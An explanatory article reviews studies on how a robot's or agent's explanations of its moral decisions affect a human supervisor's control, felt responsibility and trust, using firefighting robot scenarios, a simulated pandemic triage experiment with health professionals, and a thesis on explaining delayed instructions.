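# How explaining a robot's moral decisions affects its human supervisor's control, responsibility and trust

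## Supervising a robot that makes moral decisions

Robots that work in fires, at disaster sites or in emergency medicine may one day make life-or-death decisions. In most plans for such robots, a human supervisor watches the robot, can override it, and is responsible for the result. A small group of researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and the Dutch research organisation TNO, has run experiments to test whether supervisors benefit when the robot explains its decisions.

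Suppose a robot searching a burning office building finds three people with minor injuries in a room that is on fire. It can put out the fire first or bring the people out first. The general guideline for firefighters is to extinguish and then rescue, but it may be better to get the people out first when nobody has located the source of the fire and the smoke is spreading fast. Iron may fall from the roof and block the exit if the robot stays to fight the fire, but the fire may grow if it leaves with the people. A supervisor watching on a screen outside the building has to judge quickly whether to let the robot go ahead. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) developed this case with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*.

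### Real robots and simulated ones

The robots that Dutch fire crews use today leave moral decisions to people. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) report in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that the Rotterdam fire department already sends robots to explore and to extinguish fires where it is too dangerous for firefighters. They describe firefighting robots as mostly teleoperated, meaning that a firefighter drives the robot from a distance using its cameras and sensors. Under TenderNed's *PvE Levering Blusrobot(s)*, a list of requirements for the Amsterdam region, an operator must be able to control every function remotely with one or two joysticks, and the remote control must have a dead man's switch.

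Fire crews already use these robots. *Drones en robots van Team Digitale Verkenning afgelopen jaar 330 in actie* (Security Management) describes two such fires. At one, a robot called Brutus put out burning cars in a garage under a block of flats in Den Bosch. At the other, Brutus and a second robot, Fikthor, carried cameras into a building so that the crews could see where to aim the water. In *The Next Step*, Heinecke (2024), who manages the national team that supplies such robots, lists searching for victims among their uses but insists that they do not replace rescuers. He also advises that no rescuers should be near the robot when it works indoors. The robot may well be alone in a room with a victim, even though a person is steering it.

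*CES 2026*, a trade-fair report by Tomorrow's World Today, describes a robot from Widemount Dynamics that is marketed as more autonomous. The company claims it can work out what is burning, choose how to extinguish it and do so on its own. These decisions concern how to fight a fire, which is very different from deciding whom to save. The Ukrainian Zmiy Firefighter 2.0 is physically equipped for both firefighting and rescue. *Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (Zoria, 2026) reports that it can spray water up to 50 metres and carry wounded people out.

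The experiments are ahead of this equipment, so they simulate it. In the 2025 study by Verhagen and colleagues, the robot is a rule-based program that moves around a two-dimensional grid of 14 offices on a laptop, where icons stand for victims and fires. (One of their two simulated robots is also called Brutus.) The participant reads its messages and clicks buttons. Researchers call such a program an artificial moral agent, meaning a robot or program built to recognise or make decisions that involve moral values. The term overstates what this program does, since its moral part is a short formula.

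### Meaningful human control

Most of these designs are based on meaningful human control, the idea that humans should stay in control of, and so morally responsible for, what an autonomous system does. The idea comes from the political debate on autonomous weapons. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, cites a 2013 text by the campaign group Article 36 as an early source. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*). Besides the killing itself, people feared a responsibility gap, which Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. For example,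 a weapon might hit a wrong target that the commander did not pick and the programmer could not have foreseen, and nobody can call the weapon to account. The same problem arises when a robot leaves a victim behind.

For some years, the phrase "meaningful human control" had many supporters but no agreed meaning. The robot studies use the definition that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven gave in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from "guidance control", an idea from the debate on free will. Roughly, it means that people control what they do when their conduct is their own and responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

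The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the brigade puts lives before property, a robot that keeps cooling a storeroom while it detects a person in the next room fails this condition. A robot can meet the condition without anyone operating its controls, which is why the idea appeals to people who want both autonomous machines and human responsibility.

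The tracing condition requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. According to Verhagen and colleagues (2024), that human needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects. A supervisor who does not know that the robot can miss a person a few metres away lacks this understanding, and if no designer or commander has it either, the condition fails.

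Both conditions are abstract. Calvert argues that the concept still gives engineers too little guidance and that attempts to make it practical have diverged. The tracking condition is also ambiguous, because a supervisor's "reasons" may be those that actually motivate the supervisor (motivating reasons) or those that should (normative reasons). If a frightened supervisor wants the robot to leave the building but the situation calls for it to stay, it is unclear which reasons the robot should respond to. Verhagen and colleagues (2025) report Veluwenkamp's answer, that tracing alone should determine who is responsible. This answer is convenient for a study of explanations because tracing, unlike tracking, depends on what somebody understands.

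Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO take a stricter view, in which meaningful human control implies that humans make all the moral decisions, though a machine may carry out a decision that humans made earlier. They acknowledge that the distinction between making a decision and carrying it out can be hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that its crew took at launch, but it is much less clear whether the same is true of a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain sound. They also distinguish prior control, which people exercise before the moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise while it is happening. For the burning office, prior control would be a standing instruction such as "if you don't know where the source is, people first". People have time to think when they write such an instruction but don't know the facts of the particular fire,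 whereas a supervisor who overrides the robot during the fire has those facts but hardly any time.

### In, on and off the loop

Engineers also distinguish three levels of human involvement in the robot's work. With a human in the loop, the robot acts only with informed human approval, as when a person drives it remotely. With a human off the loop, the robot explores the building and makes its moral decisions without an operator. With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a supervisor monitors it and steps in when necessary.

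Most of the firefighting experiments concern a version of the on-the-loop arrangement called dynamic task allocation. The robot keeps the less morally sensitive decisions and passes the others to the human, who can change the division at any time by taking a decision away from the robot or handing one to it (reallocation). Moral sensitivity here means how strongly a situation bears on people's welfare, rights or values. To let a program estimate it, Verhagen and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate descriptions of fires and fitted formulas to the ratings. For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating first, the formula is

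M = 2.20 + 0.31·V − 0.41·Sₙ − 2.22·Sₛ + 1.73·Lᵤ

where M is the predicted sensitivity on a scale from zero to six and V is the number of victims. The other terms are switches that take the value one or zero: Sₙ for smoke that spreads at normal speed, Sₛ for smoke that spreads slowly, Lᵤ for a fire whose source nobody has found. Fast smoke and a known source are the starting point and add nothing. Three people, fast smoke and an unknown source therefore give 2.20 + 0.93 + 1.73 = 4.86. Had someone found the source, the score would be 3.13.

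At 4.86, the designers' cut-off determines whether the robot or the supervisor decides. The study used two versions of the robot. The more cautious one hands over every decision above 3.5, so it would pass this one to the supervisor. The other hands over only decisions above 5.0, so it would make this one itself. The supervisor would then have to notice that the robot has assigned itself a decision about three people in a burning room, and judge whether that is acceptable.

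Designers like the scheme because it spares the supervisor from approving trivial decisions and still reserves the serious ones for a person. But the robot can misjudge which decisions are serious, and Verhagen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a supervisor with too much or too little to do may miss a moral decision that the robot has made. Whether the arrangement counts as control then depends on what the supervisor knows at that moment.

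### Being responsible, feeling responsible, taking the blame

Philosophers usually hold someone morally responsible for an outcome only if the person knew enough about the situation (the epistemic condition) and controlled his or her part in what happened (the control condition). Someone can cause an outcome without controlling it, for example by stumbling against a switch. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, apply these conditions to supervisors. A supervisor has causal power if some available action would really change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives only a "pseudo-option". A supervisor has epistemic access if he or she knows enough, though not necessarily everything, about the risk and about which intervention would avert it. Control also requires what they call self-control,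 the ability to decide on an action and carry it through, which someone whose mind has wandered during a long, dull shift lacks. These conditions make a supervisor responsible, but for oversight to be effective, the supervisor must also want to avert the risk.

An explanation can improve a supervisor's knowledge. If the robot reports that it is about to fight the fire first and that the exit may become blocked, the supervisor learns something important that they may not have known. But an explanation cannot give supervisors causal power; at most, it can remind them of power they already have. If the radio link is down, or the override takes longer than the fire allows, the supervisor cannot intervene, however clear the explanation is. An explanation may also slightly reduce the supervisor's power, because reading it takes time.

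Whether supervisors are responsible for a robot's decision depends on conditions such as having the information, the time and a working override. They may be responsible without feeling responsible or being blamed, and the reverse is also possible. Researchers find out whether supervisors feel responsible by asking them. A supervisor who met all these conditions and let the robot fight the fire first because "that's the robot's job" is responsible, but may not feel it at all. A supervisor who saw the decision on screen only two seconds before the roof collapsed was never in control, but may feel dreadful for years, and an inquiry may well blame them because their name is in the log. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe this second pattern as one in which the human becomes the scapegoat for faults in the system's design. It is commonly called the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car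 that absorbs the impact.

A finding that explanations make people feel more responsible would therefore be good news only if the explanations also put them in a position to be responsible. Otherwise, the explanations would only make them feel guilty. The opposite worry is that a robot that gives reasons may seem able to answer for its own decisions. Verhagen and colleagues (2025) stipulate that explanations should not lead people to hold the artificial agent accountable.

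### Two kinds of trust

A supervisor has to trust the robot to some degree, because otherwise they would have to check everything it did and might as well drive it themselves. Researchers distinguish two kinds of trust. Capacity trust is the belief that the robot is competent and reliable, for example that it will find the people and won't get stuck in the doorway. Moral trust is the belief that it is ethical and sincere. A supervisor could reasonably have capacity trust without moral trust in a robot that finds every victim but then attends to the stockroom instead of helping them.

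A supervisor's trust in a robot should be calibrated, meaning that it matches how far the robot deserves trust. Supervisors who trust a robot too much (overtrust) approve bad decisions, while those who trust it too little (undertrust) override decisions that were right. Sterz and colleagues discuss a well-known cause of overtrust called automation bias, in which people use the machine's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They also note that human operators caught machines' errors in some studies and missed them in others, and that remedies such as training or displayed confidence scores have not helped consistently.

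The European Union has nonetheless made oversight a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act classes emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk. A change in the law has postponed the duty for these systems to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

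### What a robot can explain

The experiments compare several kinds of explanation, and the three people in the burning office will do to illustrate them.

A feature-contribution explanation (also called feature attribution) shows how much each fact about the situation raised or lowered the robot's assessment. For the office fire, it would be a small chart that starts from an average moral sensitivity score, with one bar showing how much the unknown fire source raised the score, another for the fast smoke, and so on until the total reaches 4.86.

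A consequence explanation lists the possible good and bad outcomes of each option. Here, the explanation might be that evacuating first gets three people away from the smoke but may let the fire grow, while extinguishing first may contain the fire but leave them trapped if falling iron blocks the exit.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason the robot chose one option over another. For example, the robot might say, "I am evacuating first rather than putting out the fire because the source is unknown and the smoke is spreading fast. If the source had been known and the smoke had been spreading slowly, I would have put out the fire first."

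The chart shows the robot's arithmetic, while the list of consequences describes the fire and could be entirely accurate without showing how the robot reached its decision. Verhagen and colleagues (2025) expected the consequences to increase people's moral awareness the most, because this format is close to utilitarianism, the view that right and wrong depend on outcomes. That seems plausible for a choice between two bad outcomes, but a supervisor who wants to know whether the program estimates those outcomes well may learn more from the chart.

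The hope is that explanations help the supervisor understand the robot well enough to see in time that it is about to do something wrong, and to intervene. The supervisor would then be responsible for the outcome, even when they chose to let the robot carry on, because they understood what it was doing and could have stopped it. Verhagen and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that without explanations the operator cannot exercise control accurately and in time.

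An explanation can fail at the first step, because the supervisor doesn't read it. Someone who is following a robot, a floor plan and a countdown to collapse has little attention left for a chart, and a longer explanation makes this worse. The supervisor then learns nothing, but the log will still record that the robot gave its reasons, which could make it easier to blame the supervisor afterwards.

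A supervisor who does look at the explanation may come to trust the robot without understanding its reasoning. The chart has numbers and looks competent, so the supervisor assumes that the robot probably is too. Before running their experiment, Verhagen and colleagues (2025) believed that feature contributions could lead people to overestimate the agent. They also believed that giving no extra explanation could produce overtrust, by leaving people with an incomplete picture of the agent. Trust without understanding is the harder failure to detect, because supervisors let the robot proceed whether they followed its reasoning and agreed with it or were impressed by the chart and stopped checking.

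## Pandemic triage with an artificial assistant: seven health professionals

*Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment by this group of researchers. In November 2020, seven health professionals decided who should get the last beds in a simulated hospital during a pandemic, with a computer program as their assistant. Some explanations went unread, and some participants trusted the program without examining whether they should.

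The "agent" in this study was not a robot but a program that followed a few fixed rules and showed text and decisions on a screen. But one of the three ways it worked with the professionals was dynamic task allocation, the arrangement used in most of the firefighting studies. The researchers also listened to the professionals think aloud as they worked, so the study gives an unusually close view of how people use explanations when they are busy.

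### Sixteen patients and too few beds

Each participant played the doctor in an emergency unit. Patients kept arriving on the left of the screen, and the doctor sent each one to intensive care, to a general ward or home without care. The doctor could look up a patient's age, profession, marital status, general fitness and severity of symptoms. The right of the screen showed a floor plan of the hospital, and a bar across the top counted occupied beds, recoveries and deaths.

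The researchers arranged and pilot-tested the order in which patients arrived so that dilemmas would arise over who should get the last bed. They do not report the number of beds. In a later version of the simulation, which Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring Meaningful Human Control in Human–AI Teaming*, 16 patients competed for three intensive care beds and six ward beds.

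Slow decisions also harmed patients, because those still waiting received no care and got worse. A simple linear formula changed each patient's health according to symptoms, fitness and care. The doctors had medical and ethical guidelines adapted from real Dutch ones, and were to follow their own moral values wherever the guidelines gave no answer or seemed wrong.

Everyone first handled 16 patients alone, then a new set of 16 under each of the three arrangements with the agent. After each round they filled in questionnaires, and the experimenter interviewed them about their answers. A session took about two hours. The participants found the simulation fairly realistic, on average giving both the triage and the stress it caused about 76 out of 100 for realism. Two thought the patients came too fast.

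### Three ways of sharing the decisions

The arrangements are "team design patterns", general descriptions of who does what when people and programs work together. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and three other researchers had proposed describing moral decisions this way in an earlier paper, *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (2020). The three patterns in the triage study differ mainly in how much the agent decides by itself.

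In the advice design, the doctor makes every decision. The agent shows the patient's estimated chance of survival under each kind of care and recommends one kind. To build it, the researchers asked ten people without medical expertise to assign care to each patient as if there were no shortage of beds, and to rate how much each fact about the patient mattered. The agent recommends the care that most of the ten chose or, if no bed for it is free, their next most common choice.

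The agent explained its advice in three ways, using material the researchers had prepared. A confidence explanation tells the doctor how sure the agent is, for instance by giving the number of similar past cases in which it was right. A feature-contribution explanation listed the five facts about the patient that the ten people had mentioned most for that kind of care. If the doctor went against the advice, a contrastive explanation gave reasons for choosing the recommended care over the doctor's choice. These reasons might reveal something the doctor had overlooked.

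In the divided design, which uses dynamic task allocation, the agent keeps the routine cases and assigns those that need a moral judgement to the doctor, who can overrule the allocation. An overview showed which patients were assigned to the doctor and which to the agent. A contrastive explanation suits this allocation because a case either needs a moral judgement or doesn't, so there is only one alternative to contrast. The researchers chose feature contributions to explain the agent's own intended decisions because, with three kinds of care, it is less clear which alternative to contrast with the agent's choice.

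Before the divided round, each participant answered a questionnaire about their moral values, a step known as value elicitation. It covered whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority. For each factor, they could favour one group (people over or under 60, medical workers or everyone else, men or women, people with or without children) or neither. Because the answers shaped the agent's behaviour, the program had to compose its explanations during the round.

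In the autonomous design, the agent uses the same answers to decide about every patient while the doctor watches. It waits a fixed time before carrying out each decision. The doctor can ask for the feature contributions behind a decision but cannot overrule it. Van der Waa and colleagues intend this design for work that is too fast for people, such as missile defence, or for places where communication is unreliable, such as underground search and rescue. The doctor is supposed to control the agent between sessions, by revising the values after seeing what the agent did with them. But this was the last round of the experiment, and the agent used answers given before the previous round, so no one had the chance to correct it.

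### How the agent scored a patient

In the divided and autonomous designs, each patient gets a score made up of two parts:

Score = base score + elicited score

The base score is 3 for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms and 1 for mild ones. Each preference the doctor stated adds 0.25 if the patient belongs to the favoured group and subtracts 0.25 if not. A score of 2.5 or more means intensive care, a score from 1.5 up to 2.5 means the ward, and a lower score means home.

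Suppose a doctor has given priority to people under 60 and to people with children. A 45-year-old mother with average symptoms scores 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 and goes to intensive care. A 45-year-old woman with the same symptoms but no children scores 2 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.0 and goes to the ward.

Under this rule, a single preference can never move a patient from one kind of care to another, because 0.25 is too little to cross a threshold from any of the three base scores. It can only create or break a tie. A doctor who cared only about age would therefore have seen the agent behave almost as if they had left the questionnaire blank. If a doctor stated all four preferences, a severely ill patient on the wrong side of all of them would score 2.0 and go to the ward, while a patient with average symptoms and three of the four in their favour would score 2.5 and get intensive care. The score does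 not include fitness, although the doctors could see it.

The rule also defines moral decisions very narrowly. In the divided design, the agent hands patients to the doctor when two of them have the same score and only one bed is left. (In the autonomous design, the first of the two gets the bed.) The agent in the divided design treats the mother and the woman without children as routine cases and decides both itself. The doctor had already decided that parents come first, which could justify this as a form of prior control, but the doctor was answering a general question about families before seeing how much the answer would count for any particular patient.

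### Experienced control and felt responsibility

The professionals found the advice round hard and stressful, yet most said they could cope, partly because the survival estimates saved them time. Overall, they reported adequate control. All of them thought their decisions matched the guidelines and their own values.

Opinions of the divided round were more mixed. The work went faster, and participants liked being able to concentrate on their own patients. All of them were glad that they could overrule the allocation and said this added to their sense of control. However, van der Waa and colleagues do not report how often anyone did so. One participant deliberately left patients with the agent so that they would be treated sooner.

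Five participants agreed or strongly agreed that it was difficult to keep an overview. They felt that they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because both groups needed the same beds. If the agent puts one of its patients into the last intensive care bed, this changes the doctor's next decision, even though the division of patients stays the same. The others did not feel this pressure, because they had noticed that the agent was following the values they had given it and were content to let it work.

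The autonomous round made every participant uncomfortable, mainly because they could not intervene. Four participants lost the motivation to supervise, which they blamed on the pace and their lack of overview. No participant felt that the questionnaire had given them control, even those who could see that the agent was following their answers. One participant understood the agent's reasoning but did not always agree with its decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues suspected that control feels weaker when its effects are delayed, and suggested that an agent might explain the consequences of an instruction in advance.

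People felt less responsible when they made fewer decisions. On a five-point scale, agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" averaged 4.58 in the advice round and 4.16 in the divided round. There is no published average for the autonomous round, but the interviews indicated that people felt least responsible in that round.

The difference between the two averages is small in absolute terms. In the advice round, four people gave the highest rating and three the next highest. The average for the divided round is consistent with six ratings that total 25. If we exclude the person who missed that round, the ratings fell by a total of two or three points across six people.

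The interviews were more informative than the questionnaire averages. Participants said they felt responsible for their own decisions but not for the agent's. The questionnaire could not detect this, because someone may feel strongly responsible for the patients' welfare in general without feeling responsible for half of the decisions about them.

This attitude seems reasonable in the autonomous round. The doctors had no way to stop a decision, so they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, and it would have been strange for them to feel fully responsible. The attitude is more worrying in the divided round, because a supervisor who holds it would be answerable for the outcome without feeling responsible for it. The doctors could have taken any patient back from the agent, which gave them at least the formal power to prevent a bad decision, but they still did not see the agent's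 decisions as their concern.

Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that a design has to make people feel responsible for the agent's decisions, because otherwise they will lack the motivation to control it. But they add that people who feel responsible tend to take on too much. These professionals wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when they were already overloaded. To address this, the researchers propose, but did not build, an agent that monitors the person's workload, perhaps through physiological measurements or response times, and adjusts how it works with them.

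### Explanations that people wanted and did not read

In the advice round, the participants were too rushed to form a proper opinion of the explanations. One complained about the amount of text and suggested pictures instead, a suggestion that came up again in the next round. Afterwards, the participants rated the usefulness of the explanations at 3.38 out of 5 on average.

In the divided round, four people reported making little use of the explanations. Two said that reviewing them took too long, so they left patients with the agent without reading why it had kept them. The design depends on doctors reading the explanation of the allocation, which is meant to help them notice when the agent wrongly classes a case as routine. All the participants still answered yes when the interviewer asked whether explanations were important.

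The autonomous round was a partial exception. Five people said they read explanations there, two only when they disagreed with a decision and three out of general curiosity. The other two seldom did, and one of them said that reading about one patient meant missing the decisions about three others. Everyone felt that they learned more from watching the agent than from reading. People probably read more in this round because they had no patients of their own to deal with, but it was also the round in which they could not act on what they learned.

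Participants said they did not ask for explanations mainly because of time pressure, which van der Waa and colleagues had listed among the expected disadvantages of the advice design. When participants did ask, it was usually because the agent had disagreed with them. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but if the doctor and the agent make the same mistake, nothing prompts the doctor to check.

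The favourable opinions given afterwards should probably carry little weight, because it is easy to say yes to an interviewer who asks whether explanations are important, and a rating of 3.38 is only slightly above neutral. A larger study of hospital doctors gives another reason for caution. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 physicians in Vienna four hours to review the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival in intensive care, saw a computer's estimate and then made a second estimate. About half of the time, the computer's estimate came with a chart of the factors that had supposedly influenced it most.

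The researchers measured how far the physicians moved towards the advice:

Weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

If a physician first says 60%, the computer says 30% and the physician changes to 50%, the weight is 10/30, or about 0.33. The weight is zero if the physician ignores the advice and one if he or she adopts it completely. The median weight was 0.31 with the chart and 0.35 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). But when the researchers asked the physicians months later how much they had trusted each system, the median rating was 7 out of 10 with the chart and 4 without it.

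The two "systems" were the same and gave identical estimates. The chart mixed real factors with invented ones, and its values were random. The physicians remembered trusting the system with the chart more, although the chart contained no real information about how the estimate was produced and had not made them follow the advice more closely. Their circumstances differed from those in the Dutch study. They had about three minutes per patient, and some of them questioned what the chart showed, so not all of them ignored it. Still, the result shows that doctors can look back favourably on an explanation that did not improve their use of the advice.

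### Deferring to the agent

Another reason some of the Dutch professionals didn't read the explanations was that they assumed the agent's advice reflected what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one of them said, and another thought this made the explanations unnecessary to read. In the advice round, they took the agent's agreement as confirmation that they were right, and many took its disagreement as a sign to change their decision.

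The agent's advice came from ten people with no medical expertise, not from other doctors, and those ten had been choosing care as if beds were unlimited. Experienced professionals were therefore changing their triage decisions to match the views of laypeople who had not been doing triage. Deferring to many colleagues may be quite sensible for someone with a few seconds to decide, but these professionals were wrong about whose views they were following. Knowing which facts had counted most for the agent would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

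Van der Waa and colleagues interpret the deference as possible automation bias, and note that the participants had been told to stay critical because they were responsible for the agent's behaviour. They add that the explanations were partly meant to prevent overtrust, but people who already trust the agent too much see no reason to read them. Explanations may also fail when people do read them. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which making a model more explainable did not stop experts from following wrong advice, and sometimes made mistakes harder to spot.

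Participants may have trusted the agent too much, but the study cannot show this because it did not measure how good the advice was or whether following it made people's decisions better or worse. It also cannot separate trust from haste, since a doctor might skip an explanation because the agent seems reliable or because three patients are waiting. Having the same people work through similar patients without time pressure would have helped to distinguish the two. Five participants read explanations in the autonomous round, which suggests that haste, or having their own decisions to make, was a large part of why people skipped them at other times.

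### Weak points, and the case for interviews

Everyone used the designs in the same order: alone, advice, divided, autonomous. By the last round, they had triaged up to 48 patients while talking aloud and had answered several sets of questions. They had also just lost the power to overrule the agent. Either of these could have made the autonomous design seem worse than it would have on its own. Van den Bosch and colleagues later ran a version of the experiment with 21 people from outside medicine, with the three designs in random order. Participants again liked the autonomous design least, so the order probably does not explain the discomfort. However, their ratings of their own control did not differ reliably between the designs, which makes the 2021 finding about control less certain.

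The study also had no round in which the agent worked without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations increased anyone's control. Nor can it show which type of explanation works best, because the type changed along with the design. Participants may also have found it hard to read while thinking aloud.

The reporting is inconsistent in places. One of the seven participants missed the divided round because of a technical fault, but the results for that round still cover seven people, five who struggled to keep an overview and "the other two". In the autonomous round, the five people who read explanations reportedly gave an average rating of 3.67 for how well these had helped them to understand the agent, but that average is possible with six whole-number ratings and not with five. The participants are ambulance nurses in the introduction, but in the methods section four had done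 triage as volunteers and three worked in a hospital.

The same problem affects the main result, that people preferred the advice design. Three of the seven participants prefer it in one passage, five rank it first in another, and all seven prefer it in a third. The first two figures may be compatible, because two people wanted a combination of the advice and divided designs and could have ranked advice first. The third cannot be right, because one participant favoured the autonomous design, provided that people could overrule it. The safest reading is that most participants preferred the agent to advise and that nobody wanted the autonomous design as it stood.

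Van der Waa and colleagues did not intend the numbers to be interpreted on their own. No validated questionnaire existed for measuring people's control over a task they share with an agent, so they wrote eight statements to prompt discussion. None of the statements mentions control or the agent. The researchers argue that they could learn more from interviews than from a quantitative comparison at this stage, because the simulation and the designs were new and they needed to find out what to change before testing them properly. They acknowledge that a single task is a poor basis for general conclusions.

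Seven long sessions were a reasonable choice for that purpose, and some of their findings would have been difficult to get in any other way. A questionnaire about the quality of the explanations would not have revealed that the professionals thought they were hearing from other doctors, or that in the divided round, five of them most missed the survival statistics from the advice round. The researchers had not presented these statistics as an explanation, but the professionals treated them as one and could read them quickly.

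## Explaining the delayed effects of a supervisor's instructions

The health professionals in the triage study could see the agent following the values they had given it, but none felt that answering a questionnaire had given them control. Other supervisors may end up in the same position, because a robot that works out of radio contact, or too fast for people to direct, can only receive instructions beforehand. The supervisor sets its priorities, sends it in and learns later what it did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop" and notes that people in it are late to see harm to individuals.

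Van der Waa and colleagues proposed that an agent should explain the consequences of an instruction that takes effect only after a delay. Zhang (2022) tested a version of this proposal in *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control*, a master's thesis at TU Delft. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, who worked on the firefighting studies, oversaw the thesis. No journal or conference version appears to exist under that title.

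### Why delay weakens the feeling of control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling events the sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes it as depending on a chain from intention to action to effect. People feel in control when the effect matches what they expected, and many experiments have found that the feeling weakens as the delay between action and effect grows. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian and colleagues, 2012) also found that people in a flight simulator felt less control the more the automation did for them. A supervisor who sets some priorities and then watches the robot is likely to feel less in control for both reasons, since the effects come later and the robot carries out the actions.

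Experiments of this kind mostly use delays of a few seconds or less, so applying them to a rescue mission takes some guesswork. People also get used to delays. Haering and Kiesel's *Experience of delayed effects shapes sense of agency* gives the example of an energy-saving bulb that takes seconds to brighten, yet nobody who presses the switch doubts that they turned on the light. If people can accept a delay once they know what to expect, telling them what to expect from a robot might help too.

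Some evidence for this comes from supervision tasks. Pagliari and colleagues describe an experiment by Le Goff and colleagues in which an automated system announced what it was about to do. Each message contained only the word "AVOID", an arrow and a mark showing the chosen direction. People who saw such messages felt more in control and found the system more acceptable. But the messages announced the system's next move, and a supervisor who gave instructions an hour ago also needs to know how that move relates to those instructions.

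Van der Waa and colleagues hoped that explaining the consequences of an instruction would make people feel more in control and help them judge whether it would have the effect they wanted. They suggested that the robot could simulate its behaviour under a proposed instruction. A supervisor who saw the simulation could correct the instruction before the robot set off, which would increase their actual control as well as their sense of control.

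### The rescue task and its explanations

In Zhang's experiment, each participant played the leader of a rescue team waiting outside a disaster area. The robot was a program in a two-dimensional simulation. Before the rescue began, the leader ranked five characteristics of victims by importance: gender, age, level of injury, difficulty to reach and difficulty to rescue. For each one, the leader also chose which victims should come first, such as younger people before older ones. After that, the leader watched the rescue but could not change the ranking or override the robot.

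The robot chose whom to rescue by looking at the top-ranked characteristic first. If that singled out one victim, the robot went to that person. Otherwise, it moved on to the next characteristic. The ranking therefore had far more influence than the questionnaire in the triage study, where a single preference could only create or break a tie.

To choose the explanations, Zhang showed five versions to a part-time firefighter, who ranked them against seven statements. A combination of two explanations ranked first on four statements, including the one about feeling in control, but last on ease of understanding. The firefighter also wanted explanations during the rescue and saw little use for them afterwards.

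The first part of the combination, which Zhang calls a consequential explanation, showed the leader whom the robot would rescue and which characteristic decided it. Unlike the consequence explanations in the firefighting studies, it did not describe what might happen to the victims. The second part, a counterfactual explanation, described what the robot would have done if the ranking had been different.

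Four victims from the study's data show how this works. Marielle is 18 and badly injured, Manfred is 89 and moderately injured, and Pleun, a boy of 15, and Franciska, a woman of 60, have minor injuries. Suppose a leader has put level of injury first, with the worst injured to be rescued first, and gender second, with men before women. Filling in the study's template and tidying its English gives this explanation:

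> Based on the values you set, if I have to choose between Marielle and Manfred, I will rescue Marielle because of level of injury. If you had swapped level of injury and gender, I would have rescued Manfred instead.

The first sentence connects the top of the leader's ranking to the robot's choice, since Marielle is the only victim with a severe injury. Readers can check the second by applying the rule again. With gender first, the robot would have narrowed the choice to Pleun and Manfred, then chosen Manfred based on level of injury. A leader who reads this learns that an 18-year-old's place in the queue depended on the order of two items in a list, and may want to reconsider the list, but by then it is too late to change it for this rescue.

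### What the explanations changed

Zhang recruited 34 people, most between 18 and 24, on the TU Delft campus and through personal contacts. Only half of the participants saw the explanations, and everything else was the same for both groups. Each session took about 25 minutes and included three rounds of rescues.

Zhang expected explanations to work by improving situation awareness: noticing what is going on, understanding it and predicting what comes next (projection). To measure it, the experimenter paused the simulation after each round and asked questions with right and wrong answers. At the end, participants rated five statements from 1 to 5, and their average rating was the measure of experienced control.

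| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness, all levels (0–100) | 30.39 | 41.01 | t(32) = 2.29, p = 0.029 |
| Projection only (0–100) | 26.47 | 40.20 | W = 85.5, p = 0.036 |
| Experienced control (1–5) | 3.12 | 3.10 | t(32) = 0.17, p = 0.869 |

The explanations improved people's answers about the situation but made no detectable difference to how much control they felt.

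Even the improvement is less impressive than it looks. Participants answered about 1.6 of the six projection questions correctly without explanations and 2.4 with them, while random guessing would get about 1.5. Two of the questions asked whom the robot would rescue next and why, which the explanation told them, and they had ten seconds to check the screen before answering. The higher score may largely show that some of them had read the panel. The other questions asked, for example, what the robot would do if a victim's injury were worse, and a better score on those alone would have been stronger evidence that people understood the rule.

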